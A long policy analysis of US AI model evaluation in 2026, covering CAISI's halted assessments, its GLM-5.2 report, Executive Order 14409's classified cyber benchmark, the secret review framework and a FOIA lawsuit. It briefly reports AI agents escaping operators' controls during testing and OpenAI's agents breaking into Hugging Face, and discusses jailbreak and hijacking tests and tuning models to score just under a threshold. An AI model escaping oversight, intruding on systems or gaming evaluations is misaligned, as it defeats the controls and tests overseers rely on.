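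Some assessments still came out during the halt. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that it had finished nine days earlier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, followed later that month. Officials may have exempted foreign models from the instruction or relaxed it for a time, but they do not appear to have said which.

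### What the GLM-5.2 report contained

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what readers get from a full assessment. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI ran it on its own cloud servers rather than Z.ai's. It reproduced two of the company's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly, then compared GLM-5.2 with other models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives three of the nine sets of scores, in per cent.

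| Benchmark | Test content | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code | Public | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported faults in real software | Public | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in a different programming language | Private | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

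Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability. On the public software test it does look fairly close, with 84 per cent of Mythos Preview's score. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, it reached only 52 per cent of Mythos Preview's score, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. One possible reason for the gap between the two results is that GLM-5.2's training data included the public problems, although the benchmarks also measure different skills. A customer who had only the company's figures would not have known about this gap.

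CAISI also combined its benchmarks into a single scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points higher should solve about 91 per cent of them (odds of 10 to 1). On this scale GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

The findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack but state no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI described the kinds of request it used without printing them, and warned that its biology test measured how willingly a model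 answered, not whether the answers were right. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, so these results show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts.

The assessment of Kimi K3 was narrower. TechInformed reported that in a simulated network attack, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The two institutes concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it access to the network.

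The public has no report of this kind about a new American model. The GLM-5.2 assessment included scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer filters switched off, but only for comparison with a Chinese competitor. Transformer noted that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses that AISI had found but none that CAISI had found. Readers cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing or its findings stayed private.

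### Questions from Congress and a line to the White House

On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its restrictions on new models. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department about CAISI. Khanna (2026) complained that results "are no longer being published", but in the same letter he quoted the July assessment of Kimi K3.

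In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order directed agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. It could still publish advice to companies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing.

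Its mandate stayed public too. In late November, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed the centre's tasks, which included leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The news featured on the page still included the GLM-5.2 report, then four months old.

On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. Informal reporting is harder to oversee than formal reporting because a committee has no published order to read and may not know whom to question about an instruction.

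The report did not name the office or establish that it was the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other officials, from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

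The centre had no permanent director who could have resisted. In April the White House had forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. Transformer put it at about $15 million for 2026, because the centre had also received a $10 million loan spread over two years.

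### Why officials may have stopped the reports

The White House has not given a public reason for the halt. When the Wall Street Journal asked, spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together. She also praised Cairncross.

National security is the most obvious explanation. Models such as Mythos could now carry out cyberattacks, and Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for testing to give more weight to security. The Pentagon gave a similar reason the same summer, when its weapons-testing office removed years of public reports from its website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports. But the office had by then lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget, and critics said the real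 aim was to avoid scrutiny, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

The July reports only partly fit the security explanation. A government worried about foreign spies would readily publish the weaknesses of Chinese models and hide those of American ones, but so would a government that wanted to spare American companies embarrassment. CAISI also published American models' hacking scores with the filters off, which a government worried about spies would be less likely to do.

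Other evidence points more directly to a contest between agencies. Some officials told the Journal they saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing. Others were angry that the executive order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI. The officials who spoke to the Journal may have been on the losing side, which would give them a reason to describe a security decision as a power grab. CAISI also kept a place in the government's plans. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* relayed a *Financial Times* report that CAISI and the NSA would "play a crucial role" in setting and monitoring standards for new models.

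Politics explains Burns's dismissal better than it explains the halt. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. But the halt applied to assessments in general and came under Fall, whom the administration had accepted. Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The new reporting line makes that fear reasonable, though nobody has identified a finding that officials altered.

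On present evidence, the struggle for control was probably the main reason for the timing. Officials may also have had a sincere security motive, since anyone who thinks secrets are leaking through a civilian agency will naturally want to take over its work.

### Whether the halt was justified

A short pause is fairly easy to defend. The government was deciding which agencies would judge new models, and conflicting public scores from two of them would have confused developers. Published scores could also have helped outsiders work out the limit that the order kept classified. If CAISI scored one model 40 and another 57 on a cyber test, and the government restricted only the second, readers could infer that a limit based on the same test lay between those scores. More reports would narrow the range.

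This argument doesn't cover everything CAISI stopped publishing, such as tests of whether a model refuses biology questions or whether hidden instructions in an email can hijack it. The case for a temporary halt also weakens with time. The White House had reportedly met its deadline for the testing framework by early August, but Associated Press found in November that the centre was still not publishing its research.

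Some people think the centre's move towards the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs more influence. In June the government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not tell who was a citizen. CAISI seems to have tested the technology a few days earlier, but Transformer judged that its work had little effect on the government's decision.

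The same episode shows the drawbacks of silence. Anthropic called the weakness that had alarmed the government "narrow" and argued that it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. CAISI was well placed to confirm or contradict this, but customers who had lost a product they were paying for had no published finding to consult. The five senators warned in August that such a "black-box" process could drive firms towards Chinese models, whose weights nobody can withdraw once a company has downloaded them.

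The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. The comparison is imperfect because a poor crash-test score doesn't help anyone cause an accident, while a high hacking score may help a criminal choose a model. But it works well for safeguards that protect the user. A business choosing an AI agent to handle its email needs to know how easily a stranger can hijack it, just as a driver needs to know whether the airbag works.

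Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argued that officials should explain decisions with such consequences for the public "in the public eye". He also objected to treating model safety purely as a national security matter, because that neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. CAISI's reports covered few of those subjects even when it was publishing freely, so resuming publication would address only part of his complaint.

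In the week of the executive order, OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, published a policy blueprint that called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading developers. The company also talked to administration officials about the importance of preserving CAISI's power.

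Self-interest explains much of this support. CAISI cannot block a launch, whereas analysts expected security officials to delay models they considered risky. A developer would understandably prefer CAISI, which it already knew. OpenAI's reported requests concerned the centre's funding and powers, and a company can want a competent government tester without wanting the results published. Still, OpenAI's support makes it harder to argue that the industry saw CAISI's work as a threat.

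Two bills in Congress would strengthen the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, while the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. A statute would make the centre harder to sideline, but it would bring back public reports only if it required the centre to publish them.

Congress may be the first to learn why the public reports stopped. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records promises from incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies and the government's own use of technology. From January, those chairs could subpoena the instruction that officials gave CAISI in June, if it exists in writing.

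## Executive Order 14409: a public order with a classified threshold and an unpublished framework

CAISI stopped publishing its assessments while officials were implementing Executive Order 14409. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and its text is public in the Federal Register. The order gave officials 60 days to produce a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for examining models before release. The White House has not published the framework, although the order does not make it secret.

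The order followed months of argument inside the administration. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made government review mandatory, and a later one would have given officials 90 days with each model. Trump refused to sign the 90-day version in May. Mondaq called the cut to 30 days a compromise between officials who worried about national security and those who opposed regulation.

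### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the order's official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the work to the secretaries of the Treasury, defence and homeland security. The defence secretary acts through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The order requires them to consult NIST and several White House officials but does not mention CAISI.

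Under subsection (a), these officials build a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber abilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not require a benchmark on biological or chemical weapons. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could mean that the NSA director sets the threshold, decides which models pass it, or does both. Tom's Hardware took it to mean setting the threshold, while *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) took it to mean deciding whether each model passes.

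Under the order, officials may share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and they decide what is appropriate. "Assessments" most naturally means the results for particular models. On that reading, a developer might learn that its model was covered but not how far it exceeded the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) interpreted the phrase more broadly, as allowing officials to share the threshold too.

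Subsection (b) describes the voluntary framework, which officials are to design with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order gives no criteria for choosing them, but says the purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

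The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. A developer that planned to give a model to banks and electricity companies on 1 October could let the government test it from 1 September, and might not put it on general sale until the following year. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the period as ending at public release. That doesn't match the order, but the framework may have changed the timing, and outsiders can't check because it is unpublished.

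Subsection (c) bars officials from using section 3 to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It does not limit the government's other powers, including the export controls that effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market later in June. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had wrongly designated its model could not sue based on it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets developers challenge the Commission's decisions.

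### How the framework stayed unpublished

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been completed by the 1 August deadline. People outside the industry had expected to see it, because the order classified only the benchmarking. The official replied that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This is the closest thing so far to an official explanation for not publishing the framework.

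Reports differ on which companies had seen the framework by then. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen any details. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) confirmed that companies had marked up a draft and reported that officials later showed them the final text. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies taking part are working largely from memory.

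Officials presented the framework at the White House on 4 August. Forlini's sources said the attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

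Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the order does not require publication of the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, called the decision to keep it secret "baffling" and objected that rules for such important technology could not be both secret and voluntary.

In late August the NSA's deputy director spoke publicly about the agency's part in the testing programme but did not say which companies had joined, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and found the process "productive". On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it had found no sign of when the framework might be published and that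 the White House had not answered its questions.

By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the records, and 28 organisations had written to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

The White House does not appear to have published the framework since, though it has published other voluntary arrangements with the industry. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Trump posted both pages online, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord includes no government test, so publishing it carried less risk. Still,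 its publication weakens the argument that these companies will agree to terms only in private.

### What the framework reportedly contains

Everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios (2026), in *Scoop*, that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks. It apparently does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and one source summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean" when speaking to Axios a month later.

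This definition doesn't obviously match the order's. The order covers any model that passes a cyber threshold, including open-weight models, which the reported framework excludes however well they hack. The framework's "national security risks" could also include biology. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described covered models by their general capabilities and did not mention hacking. If experts describe the same category so differently, a developer outside the talks is unlikely to know whether its next model is covered.

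Axios's sources also said that developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. The models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees' access is limited. Axios did not specify whose employees it meant, but Nolan took them to be the developer's own staff. That would make the limit important, because companies often use powerful models internally before anyone else has tested them. Officials from various parts of the government carry out the review, but the sources could not say exactly who.

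The final text reportedly has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before officials finished it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public.

### What is public and what is hidden

The table sorts these elements into the six layers of disclosure.

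| Layer | Public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and name | That the benchmark and the framework exist, and that the NSA takes part | Nothing obvious |
| Mandate and legal basis | Section 3 of the order | Any further tasks or powers in the framework |
| Leadership, staff and budget | The offices in charge, including the NSA director's | The reviewers, their number and the cost |
| Procedures, criteria and thresholds | The 30-day limit and the fact that there is a threshold | The threshold, the framework's terms and any criteria for partners |
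| Test content | That the benchmark covers advanced cyber abilities | The tasks and how officials score them |
| Findings | Whatever the government or a developer chooses to announce | Results, designations and most participants |

By October the NSA also had a named unit for AI, the Super Intelligence Security Center. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the center as one of the partners behind the federal advice on AI incidents. It is unclear whether the center runs the benchmark.

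The classified benchmark is a shallow secret, because the president announced in a public order that it would be secret. It comes close to meeting Thompson's condition that citizens can debate a decision to keep something secret, since anyone can argue that the NSA should not have this job or that the threshold should be public. The framework is further from meeting that condition, because no published rule withholds it and the public learned from leaks, a day after the official's "broadcast" remark, that the White House would not publish it.

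### The case for secrecy

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why the framework was private. Most of the available arguments for secrecy therefore come from outside the government, including some from its critics.

One argument is that a developer that knew the threshold could avoid a 30-day review by training its model to score just below it. But the framework is voluntary, so the developer could also decline to submit the model. Training the model to score below the threshold makes sense only if declining could hurt the developer. Mondaq says it may, because a company that stayed out would risk damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny from security officials.

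Secrecy may not hide the threshold from the companies best placed to exploit it, because the order lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered. Suppose the benchmark runs from 0 to 100, and a developer can estimate its models' scores from similar tests of its own. It first submits a model that should score about 50. If the NSA says the model is covered, the developer next submits one that should score about 25, and if not, one that should score about 75. Each answer halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so seven answers would narrow it to less than one point (100/2⁷ ≈ 0.8).

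Few developers could control a model's hacking ability so precisely, and the NSA could refuse to answer so many questions. Officials also reportedly asked for models that are nearly ready for launch, which leaves a developer time for only one or two attempts. Limiting questions in these ways would protect the threshold better than secrecy alone. A developer that stays below the threshold by actually making its model worse at hacking has done what the government presumably wants.

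Hickok, who opposes the order's secrecy, conceded that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. This is a good reason to hide the test tasks. If the NSA built some of them from flaws that software makers have not yet patched, publishing them would also reveal those flaws to criminals. Detailed scores might reveal similar information. These reasons don't apply to the rules on who may see a submitted model or how a company asks for a review.

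A columnist for Semafor argued that the real purpose of the reviews is to give the United States early knowledge of what a model can do, which could help with both cyberattack and defence and which it would want to keep private. That would be a reason to keep findings about an unreleased model secret, at least until other countries can buy the model. But it also gives the NSA an interest of its own in the outcome, because an agency that breaks into foreign computers may want to use a new model's abilities before anyone prepares for them. When officials decide whether to disclose a software flaw, a board that includes agencies with the opposite interest can outvote the NSA, whereas Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA director only to consult other officials, not to win their agreement.

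The same columnist thought critics were wrong to suspect the government of hiding a finished system, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compared AI testing to aviation in the 1920s, when people could fly but had not yet learned to do it safely. He wrote that private companies know more about AI safety than the government does, and that hardly anyone expects an official test to certify a model as safe.

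The undefined terms that other sources described make this quite believable, but it is a weak argument for withholding the framework. If the framework contains little, publishing it would reveal little to an adversary, and outside experts could help improve it. Publication might embarrass officials who had promised a serious review, which could explain their reluctance without justifying it. Publication would also correct any impression that going through the process means a model is safe.

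### Which objections would publication meet?

The government could publish the framework and keep the benchmark classified. The 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for roughly this in their letter. They accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public.

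Publication would most help companies outside the talks. The scheme depends on companies volunteering for reviews, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that those without a briefing would not, because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Axios's sources thought many companies with less advanced systems would fall outside the framework anyway, but a company that is catching up with the leaders still needs to know when the framework will apply to it and what it would have to do to protect its model during a review.

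The letter also warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench their models. Developers of open-weight models worry in particular that, although exclusion spares them a review, customers might come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Neither the letter nor Nolan's article gives an example of this, and the effect may be small. Publishing the framework would at least tell these developers whether they could submit a model, but it would not give them the apparent approval their competitors had.

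Nolan noted that the exclusion also seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Publication could not change this, but CAISI could test these models without any agreement, as it did with GLM-5.2.

Others fear that officials could use their discretion to punish companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic is the most obvious example of such a company. Shortly before Mythos Preview came out, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. That dispute began before the order, and none of these critics identified a case in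 which officials had used the order against a company. However, by August the White House was reportedly requiring its own approval for lists of partners, which would let it exclude a company it disliked.

A published framework would reduce this danger only if it contained definite rules. A company that lost a partner could then check the decision against a written criterion and complain if it did not match. Terms such as "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" would give the company almost nothing to check against. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" conducted out of public view. Making the process public would answer his objection to the secrecy, but companies would still feel pressure to take part.

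Allied governments also do not know whether they would qualify as trusted partners. Axios could not find out, and neither the EU nor Britain would comment. The question matters to AISI because the White House has reportedly asked American companies to hold back their newest models from it. Publishing the framework would probably settle whether AISI could count as a partner, but it would do less to address Hickok's prediction that few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their own use.

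Even if the framework were published, the NSA director would still apply a secret standard that he may also have set, and nobody outside the government could check whether he applied it to every company in the same way. Representative Lori Trahan objects to the choice of the NSA, arguing that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put civilians in charge.

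Hickok's objection about reporting would also remain. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. CBS News noted that neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's results or confirm that one took place. The order doesn't forbid any of these steps, and Congress could demand a summary by law, as it did with the process for software flaws.

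The government could start by publishing a yearly count of the models it has reviewed and the number it has designated. Because so few companies make such models, the count might sometimes reveal which model was covered. If four companies each submitted a model, the count showed one designation, and three of the companies announced that theirs were not covered, the public could infer that the fourth company's model was. This would embarrass that company more than it would help a spy, since published benchmarks usually show which models are the most capable.

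The security agencies have already published a finding without its dangerous details. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies did not name the affected systems, but they judged there was no immediate and widespread threat and urged companies to upgrade faster. They did not say that the finding came from a review under Executive Order 14409. A bank reading the statement could not tell whether its own systems were affected, but it had more reason to check them.

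Critics also point to how the government regulates other industries. Hickok cited drug approval and vehicle safety, where officials publish their criteria and courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review the records. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* drew a comparison with banks, whose outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. These comparisons support publishing the rules much more than the tests, because a hacking benchmark, unlike a crash test, can help an attacker.

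### Outside assessors and published criteria for partners

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, by Mingyan Liu, argued that the NSA director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, and that nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. The Federation proposed changes that would keep the benchmark classified.

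Liu's remedy is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These are private or university-run organisations that do long-term research for the government. Liu suggested four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies building the benchmark. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Cloud services already go through a similar process, in which an outside organisation examines the service and federal officials decide whether to authorise it for government use.

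The centres' agreements with the government restrict their outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they do depend on the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already pays the centres Liu named and would appoint the assessors. A centre that relies on the department for most of its income may be slow to tell the NSA that the agency's benchmark is badly designed. Congress could reduce this pressure by choosing the assessors itself or by receiving their reports directly.

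Liu acknowledged that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considered the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That may well be true of the money, but time is a bigger problem if the assessor has to examine every model. AISI's full sequence of tests can take more than a month, so a second team that started after the first had finished would not fit into 30 days. The assessor could instead work alongside the NSA, or review only the benchmark whenever the NSA revised it. The second option would be much cheaper and would catch a badly chosen threshold, but not a mistake or favouritism in assessing a particular model.

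Each new assessor also adds people who could leak test questions or a developer's model. The public would learn nothing directly from a classified assessment, so it would have to trust the centres as well as the NSA, unless they could at least publish whether they had found serious faults.

Liu also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. Officials might, for example, accept a water company because it runs critical infrastructure and can keep a model secure. A company that met the criteria and was refused could ask why, which would make it harder for officials to reward friends or punish critics. The order calls for agencies to offer such models to rural hospitals and community banks where appropriate. Published criteria would help these institutions too, since they are less likely than a large bank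 to have lobbyists in Washington.

Foreign spies would learn from published criteria what kinds of organisation might hold a powerful unreleased model, but the order already mentions hospitals, banks and utilities. The government could publish the criteria and keep the list of chosen partners confidential. A hostile company could pose as a suitable partner, so officials would need to check applicants individually and might reasonably keep some of those checks secret.

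## The lawsuit over the unpublished framework, and what the law counts as acknowledgement

On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests with four federal agencies for the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before their release. FOIA lets anyone request federal records, and an agency can refuse only under one of nine exemptions. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the framework, partly on the ground that it was classified, although a White House official had implied to reporters in August that it was not.

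### From the request to the refusal

Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It requested six categories of records. Three covered the framework's full text, participating companies and legal authority. The other three covered the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched in July under the same executive order.

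Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to hurry, arguing that officials would apply the framework to new models every few weeks, so slow disclosure would come too late to influence anything. According to its *Complaint* (2026), ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and the Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer in time. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its request excluded the classified benchmark and threshold and covered only what the group called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture".

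The science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) published images of the first 20 in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Officials had greyed out almost everything on those pages. Marcus learned little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides told the court that they had narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, GOLD EAGLE's terms as given to AI companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and records of the legal authority for both schemes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* said the October refusal came despite this agreement. However, narrowing a request does not normally oblige an agency to release what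 it finds.

ONCD answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any of them, even in part. It sent a Vaughn index with its letter, which described each withheld record and gave the exemption claimed for it. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case in which an appeals court recognised that people cannot argue for the release of documents they know nothing about. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the index, which Protect Democracy had posted online.

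| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

As its record of the legal authority for both schemes, the government offered the draft order, which is nine days older than the one President Trump signed. Allen (2026) had written in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, for Protect Democracy, that officials set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". The index does not prove this, because the Justice Department was not a defendant and may hold a legal opinion. But it is odd that four agencies running the schemes could produce only a draft. The index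 also contains nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms, which may not exist in writing or may be with another agency.

### Whether the framework is classified

Exemption 1 covers records properly classified under an executive order. Under Executive Order 13526, an authorised official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must also belong to a listed category, such as intelligence activities or technology that bears on national security. The order's top level, Top Secret, is for "exceptionally grave damage", and the next, Secret, is for "serious damage". In its letter, ONCD predicted "grave damage", which matches neither, so the wording does not show the document's classification level.

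The official whose August remark to Axios implied that the framework was unclassified may have been mistaken. Alternatively, only some passages may be classified, such as any that describe the secret benchmark, and Exemption 1 would then not protect the rest.

Or someone may have classified the text after Protect Democracy asked for it. Executive Order 13526 allows this if the agency considers each document separately and a senior official directs the decision. It forbids classifying information to hide a breach of the law, avoid embarrassment, restrain competition or delay the release of something that needs no protection. A judge could check the timing fairly easily, since classified documents are supposed to show who classified them and when. A date after 7 August would look bad for the government but would not settle the case by itself.

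The briefings for AI companies raise a similar doubt, because Axios reported that officials showed the companies both a draft and the final text. Company employees can hold security clearances, so the briefings don't prove that the framework was unclassified. But if some attendees had no clearance, the government would have to explain why it showed them a document whose disclosure could gravely damage the country.

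Judges usually give considerable weight to an agency's prediction of harm if it is specific. FOIA Advisor, a website on information law, describes a ruling that let the Commerce bureau withhold proposals to restrict exports to foreign companies. The bureau had explained that releasing them could reveal whom American intelligence was watching and what it could collect. ONCD would need to explain just as specifically what an adversary could do with seven pages of procedure. It might be able to if the pages describe how the government secures the models it receives, but that would not justify withholding how a company applies for a review.

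### The claim under another statute

Exemption 3 covers information that a separate statute protects from disclosure. Intelligence agencies often cite the National Security Act, which protects their sources and methods. The Department of Justice quotes a September 2025 ruling in which the judge found that Exemptions 1 and 3 therefore raised the same basic question.

ONCD instead cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That Act encourages companies to tell the government about attacks, and in return bars officials from releasing the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share. An indicator might be the address of a server that hackers use. A policy document that officials wrote themselves does not look like either. The framework might quote some protected information, but that seems unlikely to fill all seven pages.

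ONCD's claim could still matter a good deal. In the export case, the judge repeated an earlier view that agencies need not separate out the harmless parts of a record properly withheld under Exemption 3. If a court took this view and accepted the claim, it might let ONCD withhold the entire framework because of a few protected lines.

### Can an adopted policy count as deliberation?

Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. These include legal advice, advice to the president and discussion before a decision, which officials might conduct less frankly if they expected it to become public. The draft executive order fits this description well. The framework fits only if it was still under discussion or is covered by some other privilege.

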